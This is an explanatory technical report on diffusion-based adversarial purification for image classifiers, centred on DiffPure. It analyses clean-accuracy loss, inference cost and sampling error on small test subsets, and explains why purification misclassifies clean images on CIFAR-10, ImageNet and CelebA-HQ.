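# Clean-accuracy loss and inference cost of diffusion-based adversarial purification

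## What is diffusion-based purification, and how are its accuracy and cost measured?

Diffusion-based adversarial purification is a defence for image classifiers against deliberately manipulated inputs. Before the classifier receives an image, a purifier adds random noise to it and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The manipulation is expected to disappear along with the noise. Diffusion models, which are also used in many image generators, are neural networks that learn to turn noise gradually into pictures resembling their training data. The defence does not require changing the classifier or knowing the attack in advance. However, it causes the classifier to make more mistakes on images that nobody has attacked, and each image needs tens to hundreds of passes through a large network.

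To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an image x that the classifier labels correctly and adds a perturbation δ, usually too faint for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels x + δ. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, and under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) uses pixel values from 0 to 1, so the common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

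The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The trained classifier runs without a purifier, but Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that its robustness often doesn't extend to attacks it wasn't trained on.

### One image through DiffPure

Much of the later work modifies a procedure called DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Take a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and suppose that an attacker may already have altered it. DiffPure first mixes the image with Gaussian noise z:

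x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

In the forward process, time t runs from 0 (the untouched image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0. The process adds noise in many small steps, but the formula computes their combined effect at once, so this half of the procedure takes almost no compute. DiffPure stops adding noise early, at a noise level t* that the defender chooses.

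The noise schedule β(t) determines how fast α falls, through α(t) = exp(−∫β), with the integral running from 0 to t. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the usual schedule as a variance per step that rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At t* = 0.1, which Nie and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 budget, this schedule gives α ≈ 0.90. The cat keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1. That is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel, which is about 0.06 on the same scale.

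Nie and colleagues support this step with a theorem. If clean and adversarial images both go through the forward process, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, can only shrink as t grows. However, the theorem concerns whole distributions and does not guarantee that a particular image of a cat will still look like a cat afterwards. t* must therefore be large enough for the noise to remove the perturbation, but small enough to preserve the subject of the picture.

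The second half is the reverse process, which starts from the noised cat at t* and works back to t = 0. It requires the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noised images, which gives the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable. A neural network supplies an estimate of it. In the common formulation, which Lee and Kim set out, the network receives the noised image and the time t and predicts the noise that the image contains, and its training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − α(t)) gives the score s, so the two quantities carry the same information. One reverse step of length Δ is then

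x(t − Δ) = x(t) + ½β(t) · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] · Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · z

with a new draw of z each time. Nie and colleagues set Δ = 0.001, so a noise level of 0.1 means 100 reverse steps and 100 runs of the network. As a check they also tried steps a tenth as long and found that robust accuracy barely changed. After the last step the classifier receives the purified image and labels it like any other.

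Taking 100 short steps produces fine detail that a single-step estimate of the clean image would lack. The network predicts all of the noise at every step, so subtracting its first prediction and rescaling would give an estimate after one run. But many different clean images could have produced the same noised one, and the estimate from a network that minimises squared error is their average, the posterior mean, which lacks the fine detail of any one of them. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) recalls this standard result in its background section. The reverse process therefore uses each prediction to move only a short distance, to a slightly lower noise level where fewer clean images are compatible with the current one and the next prediction is sharper. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion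 GANs* (2021) describes a step of the DDPM sampler, the original step-by-step method for diffusion models, this way: the sampler first predicts the clean image, then draws a slightly less noisy image consistent with both that prediction and the current image. Short steps also reduce numerical error, because the update formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

The purified output is random because the forward process draws noise once and the DDPM sampler draws more at every reverse step except the last. Some samplers, such as standard DDIM, add no noise during the reverse process, but the forward noise still makes their output vary between runs. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, adding noise during the reverse process shrinks errors that have already accumulated but increases the error from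 taking steps of finite length.

The same image of a cat can be classified as a cat after one purification run and occasionally as a dog after another. Some systems purify the image several times and take a vote. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, call each run a draw and the rule that turns the draws into one decision the readout. Both are part of the defence, so a system that votes over ten draws is a different defence from one that uses a single draw, with its own accuracy and inference cost.

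### Measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unattacked test images that the whole system, including the purifier, classifies correctly. The purifier cannot distinguish attacked images from clean ones, so it processes and alters both. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifier responses and found that diffusion purifiers make stronger structured changes to clean inputs than simple filters or JPEG compression do.

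The clean-accuracy loss is a classifier's clean accuracy without the purifier minus its clean accuracy with the purifier, in percentage points. Lin and colleagues use the same definition under the name "clean cost". Both measurements must use the same classifier, because a system can have higher clean accuracy even though its purifier causes a larger loss. For example, if one purifier takes a classifier from 95% to 90% and another takes a better classifier from 97% to 91%, the second system is more accurate, but its loss is 6 points rather than 5. The loss can't be calculated from the finished system's accuracy alone, and using a different classifier as the baseline mixes the purifier's effect with the difference between the classifiers. Croce and colleagues followed the same principle in a case study of nine defences that do extra computation on each input, reporting the robust accuracy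 of each defence alongside that of its underlying classifier. Comparing a purifier with an adversarially trained classifier is useful for choosing a defence, but it doesn't measure the purifier's clean-accuracy loss.

Diffusion models usually work at a fixed resolution, and many purifiers first resize the image to fit. Any accuracy lost through resizing is part of the purifier's clean-accuracy loss, so the baseline should be the classifier's accuracy on images as it would receive them without the defence.

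Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated perturbation budget. An ideal attack would find the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. Real attacks may miss it, so Croce and colleagues treat measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true value. A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. The relevant test for a purifier is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the classifier, the purifier and all their parameters, but not the random numbers the purifier will draw.

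### Measures of cost

The simplest measure of inference cost is the number of forward passes through the diffusion network, which papers call the number of function evaluations (NFE). It usually equals the number of reverse steps multiplied by the number of draws, although some solvers evaluate the network twice per step. NFE does not depend on hardware, so it is convenient for comparing samplers that share a network. It is a poor guide for comparing different networks, because a pass over a 256 × 256 image takes far more arithmetic than a pass over a 32 × 32 one.

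Users notice how long purification takes, which can be measured in more than one way. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes latency, the time the model needs to process an example or a batch, from throughput, the number of examples it processes in a given period. If a machine processes a batch of 100 images in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second but its latency is one second. In purification, each reverse step needs the result of the previous one, so the 100 evaluations for the cat have to run one after another. A bigger batch or a second processor can raise throughput by processing more images in parallel, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any single image. Voting over ten draws takes ten times the arithmetic, but the draws are independent, so a processor with spare capacity can run them together with little added latency.

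A third measure is the number of arithmetic operations, which papers report as FLOPs. This count is the same on every machine, but it doesn't reflect how much of the work can run in parallel or how long the processor waits for data from memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of efficiency in language processing, also notes that such counts often fail to predict real speed. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient. A paper that reports a tenfold speed-up may mean a tenth of the evaluations, operations or seconds, and a tenfold reduction in one need not produce the same reduction in the others.

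Croce and colleagues express a defence's running time as a multiple of the bare classifier's running time. This makes the overhead clear, but the multiple depends as much on the classifier as on the defence, so the same purifier has a lower multiple with a slow classifier than with a fast one.

### How much a 512-image test can tell

Adaptive attacks on a purifier take so much computation that researchers seldom run them on a whole test set. Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on all test images but robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512, and Lee and Kim adopted that subset for their own experiments. If the true accuracy is p and the sample has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 512, this is about 1.3 percentage points for p = 0.9 and about 2 for p = 0.7. Roughly 95% of samples give an accuracy within two standard errors of the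 true value.

| True accuracy | Standard error, 512 images | 95% range, 512 images | Standard error, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 points | ± 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 90% | 1.3 points | ± 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 70% | 2.0 points | ± 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points | ± 4.3 points | 0.5 points |

The last column corresponds to the full CIFAR-10 test set. When two papers each test on their own 512 images, the difference between their accuracies includes sampling error from both. At accuracies near 70%, that difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a gap of less than about 5.6 points could easily be due to chance.

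For eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under ℓ∞ attack, Nie and colleagues compared robust accuracy on their 512-image subset with the full-test-set figure from RobustBench, a public benchmark. The largest gap was 3.0 points (59.2% against 56.2%), which is unremarkable for a standard error of 2.2 points. But ten of the eleven classifiers did better on the subset, and the average gain across all eleven was a little over a point, so the subset was probably a bit easier than the test set as a whole. Nie and colleagues avoided this bias by using the rival classifiers' subset scores in their comparisons. Comparing a purifier's subset score with a full-set score from a public ranking reintroduces the bias.

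Testing two systems on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy, because only the images on which they disagree contribute to the standard error. Suppose a classifier gets 482 of 512 images right alone and 462 with a purifier in front of it, because purification causes 30 new mistakes and corrects 10 old ones. The loss is 3.9 points. Its standard error is 1.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples, but 1.2 if they are paired. Lin and colleagues do the equivalent with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test images 10,000 times and recalculates the difference each time.

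The "±" after many accuracies in this literature usually excludes sampling error. Lee and Kim, for instance, report the standard deviation over five runs. When every run uses the same 512 images, this measures how much the result varies because of the procedure's randomness, but not how much it depends on which images were chosen. An entry such as 70.0 ± 0.4 could therefore still be 3 points away from the accuracy on the full test set.

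## How much accuracy does purification lose on clean images?

DiffPure lowers a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the noise level. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the loss is probably 7 to 8 points and could be as high as 13. Nie and colleagues don't report these losses directly, because their main tables omit the classifier's accuracy without the purifier. The table below therefore compares their results with accuracies that other sources publish for the same networks. The undefended accuracy for CelebA-HQ, a dataset of face photographs, is an estimate.

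| Dataset | Classifier | t* | Without purifier | With DiffPure | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 94.78% | 91.03% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 94.78% | 89.02% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 76.13% or 80.86% | 67.79% | 8.3 or 13.1 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.15 | 78.47% or 81.60% | 71.16% | 7.3 or 10.4 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.15 | unknown | 73.63% | unknown |
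| CelebA-HQ | Eyeglasses | 0.4 | about 99.4% | 93.87% | about 5.6 |
| CelebA-HQ | Eyeglasses | 0.5 | about 99.4% | 93.77% | about 5.7 |
| CelebA-HQ | Smiling | 0.4 | about 93.7% | 89.78% | about 3.9 |
| CelebA-HQ | Smiling | 0.5 | about 93.7% | 87.62% | about 6.1 |

The CIFAR-10 baseline accuracy is fairly certain. RobustBench lists 94.78% for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network. Nie and colleagues ran their attacks with RobustBench's code but did not name the classifier weights they loaded. Lee and Kim, who re-evaluated DiffPure a year later, said they used RobustBench's weights. They report accuracies of 90.07% at t* = 0.1 and 91.41% at t* = 0.075, which would make the losses 4.7 and 3.4 points. These are slightly smaller than the table's losses, but the difference is within the sampling error of Lee and Kim's 512 images.

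For ImageNet, the baseline depends on which pretrained weights the researchers used. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists an older ResNet-50 at 76.13% and a newer one at 80.86%, and it also lists two versions of WideResNet-50-2. Nie and colleagues don't say which versions they used. The older ones are more likely for a 2022 paper, because the library's original loading command fetches them and users couldn't choose a version until release 0.13. If they used the older weights, DiffPure loses 8.3 points with ResNet-50 and 7.3 with WideResNet-50-2. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, has 73.63% accuracy with DiffPure, but its loss can't be calculated because neither PyTorch nor Nie and colleagues give its undefended accuracy.

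Part of the ImageNet loss may come from resizing. The diffusion model works at 256 × 256 pixels, while PyTorch's accuracies are based on preprocessing matched to each set of weights. According to PyTorch's documentation, the wrong preprocessing can lower accuracy. Running the classifier on images resized the same way but without diffusion would separate the two effects.

When an attacker doesn't know about the purifier, the system makes about as many mistakes on attacked images as on clean ones, so the clean-accuracy loss matters there too. Nie and colleagues computed attacks against the classifier alone, which reduced its accuracy to zero, and then passed the attacked images through DiffPure. The system classified 89.58% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 67.01% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, both within one percentage point of its clean accuracy.

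### Eyeglasses and smiles

CelebA-HQ contains high-quality photographs of celebrities' faces, and the two classifiers detect eyeglasses and smiling, respectively. Nie and colleagues again don't report accuracy without a purifier, but it can be estimated from their tests of four older purifiers on the same classifiers. With one of these, a variational autoencoder that compresses the image into a code and rebuilds it, the eyeglasses classifier scored 99.43% on clean images and 0% under attack. A purifier that stops no attacks has presumably changed little that the classifier relies on, so the classifier's own accuracy should be close to 99.43%. For smiling, three of the older purifiers gave between 93.49% and 93.68%, and the table uses the highest. The true baselines could be slightly lower than these figures, because a purifier can also correct a few of the classifier's mistakes.

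At t* = 0.4, purification raises the eyeglasses classifier's error rate from about 0.6% to 6.1%. The smiling classifier starts with ten times as many errors, but purification adds fewer. This fits the idea that purification does the most harm when the classifier relies on a thin structure, such as a spectacle frame. At this t*, the usual noise schedule reduces the image's contrast to 44% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.90 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1. A line a few pixels wide is unlikely to survive that, whereas a mouth covers a larger area.

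The results at t* = 0.5 complicate this explanation. The extra noise lowered the eyeglasses classifier's accuracy by only another 0.1 points, but lowered the smiling classifier's by 2.2. Perhaps the frames that noise can hide had already disappeared at 0.4, leaving mainly sunglasses and heavy rims, while smiles continued to fade. Separate error rates for faces with and without glasses would help test this, but Nie and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If few of the people photographed wear glasses, a purifier could erase most pairs and still lower overall accuracy by only a few points.

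These noise levels are high because the attacker had a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the one used on CIFAR-10. Raising the noise level from 0.4 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 89.47% to 90.63% for eyeglasses and from 55.73% to 59.12% for smiling. Both results come from BPDA+EOT, an attack that replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation and averages over the purifier's randomness. Lee and Kim later found this attack much too weak for this kind of defence. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA+EOT but 46.84% under an attack with better gradients. So the 2-point loss of clean accuracy for smiling is well measured, but the gain in robust accuracy is uncertain.

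### How the loss grows with the noise level

Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they raised t* on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1, the two settings in their tables, added 25 reverse steps and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points.

Clean accuracy may fall faster as t* increases. In another experiment from the same paper, drawing t* at random between 0.075 and 0.125 for each purification, instead of fixing it at 0.1, lowered clean accuracy from 89.02% to 88.04%. If accuracy fell in a straight line over that range, the lower draws would offset the higher ones and the average would not change. The difference is only about one percentage point, though, and a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 still scored 88.2% with t* fixed at 0.125.

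As the noise level increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell. The noise level at which it peaked depended on the attack, and was highest, at t* = 0.15, for an attack that shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. A defender who wants the best protection against such shifts therefore has to give up more clean accuracy than one concerned only with small pixel changes.

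Clean accuracy also depends on how the reverse process runs. When Nie and colleagues replaced their random reverse process with a deterministic one at t* = 0.1, clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Lee and Kim used stronger attacks and measured robust accuracy of 46.84% for the random version and 35.96% for a deterministic one with ten reverse steps. The 1.8-point gain in clean accuracy therefore comes with a loss of robust accuracy closer to 11 points than to 31.

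Lee and Kim tested a wider range of noise levels on CIFAR-10, from 30 to 300 forward steps (t* from 0.03 to 0.3), which raises the variance of the added noise from 0.012 to 0.606. Clean accuracy fell as noise increased throughout this range. Robust accuracy under PGD+EOT rose up to 200 steps and then declined. This attack builds the perturbation in many small steps, following gradients averaged over repeated purifications. With little noise, the DDPM sampler had higher robust accuracy than DDIM, but beyond 200 steps DDIM had higher clean and robust accuracy.

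The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because it used five reverse steps at every noise level. Each reverse step had to undo six forward steps when there were 30, and sixty when there were 300, so the noisier images were also denoised more coarsely. DiffPure takes one reverse step per forward step, so its clean accuracy may fall more slowly as noise increases.

An ImageNet result from the same paper is consistent with this. With ResNet-50, 200 forward steps and few reverse steps, Lee and Kim measured 64.80% clean accuracy, which fell to 59.06% when they purified each image twice in succession. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.96% for DiffPure at the equivalent t* = 0.2, also with ResNet-50. Different classifier weights could account for up to half of the 9-point gap between 64.80% and 73.96%, and sampling error for some of the rest.

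Pei and colleagues also give results for two higher noise levels. The table adds how much of the original image remains at each level, calculated from the usual noise schedule.

| t* | Contrast kept | Noise standard deviation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD+EOT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.58 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 0.90 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

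Clean accuracy falls unevenly as the noise level rises. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by about 1 point and raises robust accuracy by almost 8 points, which looks like a good tradeoff. The next increase lowers clean accuracy by another 11 points and erases most of the robustness gain, presumably because that much noise destroys the subject of the picture as well as the adversarial perturbation.

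The absolute values are harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues measured 67.79% at t* = 0.15, yet Pei and colleagues report about 6 points more at t* = 0.2, where the noise is higher. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, which is three standard errors even if Pei and colleagues measured clean accuracy on only 512 images. The newer ResNet-50 weights are a likelier explanation. Pei and colleagues took their classifier from PyTorch without naming the version, and the newer one starts 4.7 points higher. If they used it, DiffPure loses 6.9, 8.0 and 19.1 points at the three noise levels. With the older weights, it would lose 2.2, 3.3 and 14.4 points. A loss of only 2 points at t* = 0.2 would be strange, because DiffPure lost 8 points at t* = 0.15 in Nie and colleagues' test.

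Pei and colleagues state an attack budget of 8/255 for these tests, but their rows for adversarially trained classifiers match Lee and Kim's results at 4/255 to the second decimal. The robust accuracies in the table may therefore be for the smaller budget.

### Newer purifiers and harder tasks

Pei and colleagues' own purifier adds more noise where the classifier's attention is concentrated and less elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench, it reaches 93.16% clean accuracy, a loss of 1.6 points, and 59.38% robust accuracy under PGD+EOT at 8/255. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, the figures are 93.36% and 59.79%. On ImageNet its clean accuracy is 74.51%, a loss of 1.6 points if the classifier used the older ResNet-50 weights or 6.3 if it used the newer ones. The gap between those two losses is larger than the differences between many of the purifiers that Pei and colleagues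 compare, so a ranking by clean accuracy means little unless every purifier was tested with the same classifier weights.

Even this 2025 paper uses ResNet-50 for its ImageNet tests. PyTorch lists classifiers with up to 88.55% accuracy, and it isn't clear from ResNet-50 results whether those would lose more or less. A more accurate classifier might be less affected by slight changes to an image, but its extra accuracy might also depend on the fine detail that purification removes. The closest evidence is from DiffPure, where the more accurate WideResNet-50-2 lost about a point less than ResNet-50 with the older weights. That difference is too small to support either view.

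Purification at the same noise level seems to reduce clean accuracy more on harder tasks. Lee and Kim tested DiffPure on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, and measured 97.85% clean accuracy at t* = 0.075. They don't report accuracy without purification, but it can't exceed 100%, so the loss on their test images is at most 2.2 points. The same architecture at the same noise level loses between 3.4 and 3.8 points on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, but digits are simpler shapes than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the SVHN result has a standard error of 0.6 points and the purifiers used different diffusion models.

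The contrast is clearer at t* = 0.4, where DiffPure loses about 4 to 6 points on the two face attributes and 14 to 19 on ImageNet. Some of this gap comes from the number of classes. A classifier with no useful evidence can still guess a yes-or-no attribute correctly half the time, but it will almost never guess the right class out of 1,000. ImageNet also includes many dog breeds, and a slight change to the coat or muzzle can make one breed look like another.

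Comparing each dataset at its usual noise level is less informative, because the noise level and image size both change. The loss rises from 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 to about 8 on ImageNet, but the noise level t* also rises, from 0.1 to 0.15. ImageNet's larger image size reduces the loss, because an object that covers thousands of pixels stays recognisable under noise that would hide it in a 32 × 32 image.

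The pattern also reverses if the loss is measured relative to the classifier's original errors. With the older weights, DiffPure increases ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet by about a third, from 23.9% to 32.2%. On CIFAR-10 the error rate doubles, from 5.2% to 11.0%, and for eyeglasses it increases tenfold. Purification can therefore do the most noticeable damage on easy tasks, where users are accustomed to a nearly perfect classifier.

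## Why does purification make a classifier misread a clean image?

Purification can turn a correctly classified clean image into a misclassified one in four ways. The added noise can hide the details that separate one class from another. The reverse process can then replace them with details from the wrong class. Even if the subject is preserved, the purified image may have textures or colours that the classifier handles badly. The diffusion network and the solver, the numerical procedure that takes the reverse steps, also make errors. A system's clean accuracy reflects all four effects, but simple calculations put limits on some of them.

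### Noise hides small details

In the linear noise schedule, β(t) rises from 0.1 to 20, and its integral from 0 to t is 0.1t + 9.95t². Dividing the noised image by √α restores its original contrast and leaves the original image plus noise. At t* = 0.1, where α ≈ 0.90, this noise has a standard deviation of

σ = √((1 − α)/α) ≈ 0.34

on the pixel scale of −1 to 1. At t* = 0.15, DiffPure's setting for ImageNet, σ is about 0.52. Both are several times the 0.063 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

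The reverse process and the classifier work only from the noised image, so together they form a single rule for assigning it a class. No such rule can do better on average than choosing the most probable class given that image. The error rate of that choice is therefore a floor, and neither a larger diffusion model nor a better classifier can get below it. The floor is lower if the system purifies the same input several times with fresh noise and takes a vote, because the noised copies together contain more information than one of them.

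The lowest possible error rate for real photographs is unknown because it depends on the true distribution of images, but it is easy to calculate for just two possible images. If they are equally likely and a Euclidean distance D apart, the best rule confuses them with probability Φ(−D/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two versions of a CIFAR-10 image differ by 0.2 in each of the 12 colour values of a 2 × 2 pixel patch. Then D is 0.69, and at σ = 0.34 the best rule picks the wrong version 15% of the time. If the same difference covers a 10 × 10 patch, D is 3.5 and the error falls to about two in ten million. Noise that looks heavy on each pixel can therefore erase a small detail, such as a cat's whisker, while leaving larger features, such as its outline, almost intact.

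The formula also shows why the noise has to be so much stronger than the perturbation. A perturbation that changes every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 also has a length of about 3.5. Someone who knew both the clean image and the perturbation could almost always tell whether the noised image contained the perturbation. The purifier has neither, but some information about the perturbation remains in the noised image, even though the noise is five times stronger on each pixel.

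Broad categories survive far more noise than DiffPure adds. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to 10,000 ImageNet images, denoised them and compared a classifier's responses before and after. Responses in the early layers, which capture local features, changed first and gradually, while the final class scores changed abruptly at about half of the full diffusion time. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores. Their theory puts the transition for small ImageNet images where 29% of the contrast remains, or t ≈ 0.5 on the linear schedule, and for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes at 24%, or t ≈ 0.53. These values depend on how the pixels are scaled.

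DiffPure already loses several points on ImageNet at t* = 0.15, well before these transitions, probably because similar classes become indistinguishable earlier than pandas and seashores do. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) show that two classes shaped like Gaussian clouds start to blur together when the squared distance between their centres, divided by the variance around them (noise included), falls to around 1. Neighbouring classes reach this point with less noise. Handke and colleagues also tracked the uncertainty about individual ImageNet classes in a trained diffusion model and identified the range of noise in which each class emerged. A floor for ImageNet would therefore combine many pairwise confusions, and similar dog breeds would probably contribute at much lower noise than pandas and seashores.

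### The reverse process draws one possible image

Many clean images can produce the same noised image, so even a perfect diffusion model would sometimes return an image of a different class.

Suppose an image is a single number, −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the two classes are equally common. The purifier adds noise with standard deviation s. The best rule is to choose the class with the same sign as the noised number. This rule fails when the noise pushes the number across zero, which happens with probability Φ(−1/s).

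An exact reverse process instead draws −1 or +1 at random, using their probabilities given the noised number. If +1 has probability p, the original and the independent draw disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Always choosing the more likely value gives the lowest possible error, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Since 2p(1 − p) is at most twice that, drawing at random at most doubles the error. The same limit holds for any number of classes. If class k has probability pₖ, a random draw is wrong with probability 1 − Σpₖ², which is at most twice the lowest possible error, 1 − max pₖ.

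| Noise s | Best rule | Drawing one image | Twice the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 7.7% | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 22.5% | 31.7% |

The error rate for drawing is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all noised numbers. It also follows from a formula that Biroli and colleagues derived for a related experiment, in which they started two independent reverse processes from the same noisy state and calculated how often both ended in the same class. The formula applies here because, when the reverse process is exact, the original and purified images are related in the same way as the results of those two runs. In this example, drawing produces roughly 50% more errors than the noise makes unavoidable.

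A deterministic reverse process avoids the extra errors here. The pulls toward the two classes cancel at zero, so a number that starts positive never becomes negative. This may partly explain why Nie and colleagues measured higher clean accuracy with a deterministic sampler, although its robust accuracy was much lower. Voting over many draws from the same noised number also approaches the best rule. So does a single-step estimate, because the average of the two candidates lies on the same side of zero as the more likely one.

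Drawing is most likely to go wrong on unusual images. If only a tenth of the images are +1 and s is 0.5, an exact reverse process turns 9% of the +1 images into −1, but only 1% of the −1 images into +1. This happens because the purifier weighs each candidate by how common it is as well as by how well it fits the noised number. *DensePure* (2022), which presents a purification method, similarly proves that a diffusion model returns an adversarial example to the corresponding clean image with high probability if the density of such clean images in the data is high enough. An image of an animal in an odd pose may not meet that condition.

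Experiments on CIFAR-10 confirm that the purifier's randomness has a large effect on the image it returns. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, purified the same image repeatedly and found an average correlation of only 0.22 between the directions in which purification moved it. When they fixed the random numbers and varied the input slightly instead, the correlation was 0.93. By their measure, the randomness caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as changing the input by the size of an adversarial perturbation.

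Purification also moved attacked images further from the clean originals. The Euclidean distance, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 1.08 to 3.64. With a DDIM sampler, the final distance was 2.81. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Yet a standard statistical comparison of image collections found that the purified images resembled the clean dataset more closely than the attacked images had. This combination is what one would expect if purification draws a new plausible image instead of recovering the original.

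### The classifier receives unfamiliar images

If the reverse process were exact, ordinary test images would have the same distribution after purification as before. Some would change class, but the classifier would be no worse at recognising what the purified images show. It faces unfamiliar images only if the purifier leaves artefacts or the input differs from the diffusion model's training data.

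Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that a mismatch between how classifiers and diffusion models are trained is an important cause of errors. Classifier designers often vary the colours and orientation of training images so that the classifier learns to tolerate such changes. Diffusion model designers usually don't, because the model would then generate unnatural pictures. A purifier may therefore make an unusual but recognisable image more typical, but harder for the classifier to recognise.

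Chen and Lu built MAEP (Masked AutoEncoder Purifier) as an alternative that doesn't use diffusion. During training, MAEP receives attacked images with half of each image masked out in small patches. It learns to reproduce the clean version of the visible half and to fill in the masked half. At test time it processes the whole, unmasked image. It adds no random noise, and its training explicitly rewards keeping the original picture, which DiffPure's training does not.

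Chen and Lu compared MAEP on ImageNet with several diffusion purifiers. DDA was designed to repair corrupted images rather than attacked ones. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input to guide the reverse process. The two versions of ScoreOpt adjust the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure that is higher when pixel errors are smaller, and the equivalent typical change per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

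| Purifier | PSNR | SSIM | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | 34.80 dB | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| DDA | 25.51 dB | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| DiffPure | 25.50 dB | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| MimicDiffusion | 22.06 dB | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| ScoreOpt-O | 22.01 dB | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| ScoreOpt-N | 15.99 dB | 0.31 | 0.32 |

DiffPure changes pixels about three times as much as MAEP does, a PSNR gap of 9.3 dB. Drawing a random candidate can explain only 3 dB of that gap, because with an exact reverse process, a drawn image has twice the mean squared error of the best possible estimate from the same noised image. Most of the gap must therefore come from the noise itself or from imperfections in the diffusion model.

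MAEP also preserves more clean accuracy than DiffPure. A ResNet-50 scores 80.85% on ImageNet without a purifier, 77.97% with MAEP and 70.01% with DiffPure, though Chen and Lu took the DiffPure result from another paper. However, pixel differences don't reliably predict accuracy. DDA alters images as much as DiffPure does, yet its clean accuracy is 77.92%. This may be because DDA uses a low-pass filter to preserve large-scale structure. Another possible reason is that DDA's original design combines the classifier's predictions for the original and processed images, which could raise clean accuracy without improving the processed image. DDA gives little protection against attacks, with a robust accuracy of 1.37%.

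Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet images to match the palettes of 20 others, and the clean accuracy of DiffPure, MimicDiffusion and ScoreOpt fell about twice as much as MAEP's. They show these results only in charts, so the exact losses aren't available. Nie and colleagues had already named sensitivity to colour as a limitation of DiffPure. The diffusion network probably handles unfamiliar colours badly. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because a change of palette covers thousands of pixels, so noise at t* = 0.15 can't hide it. The diffusion purifiers also had larger drops on ImageNet-C, a set of images with common corruptions, but that test measured robust accuracy rather than clean accuracy.

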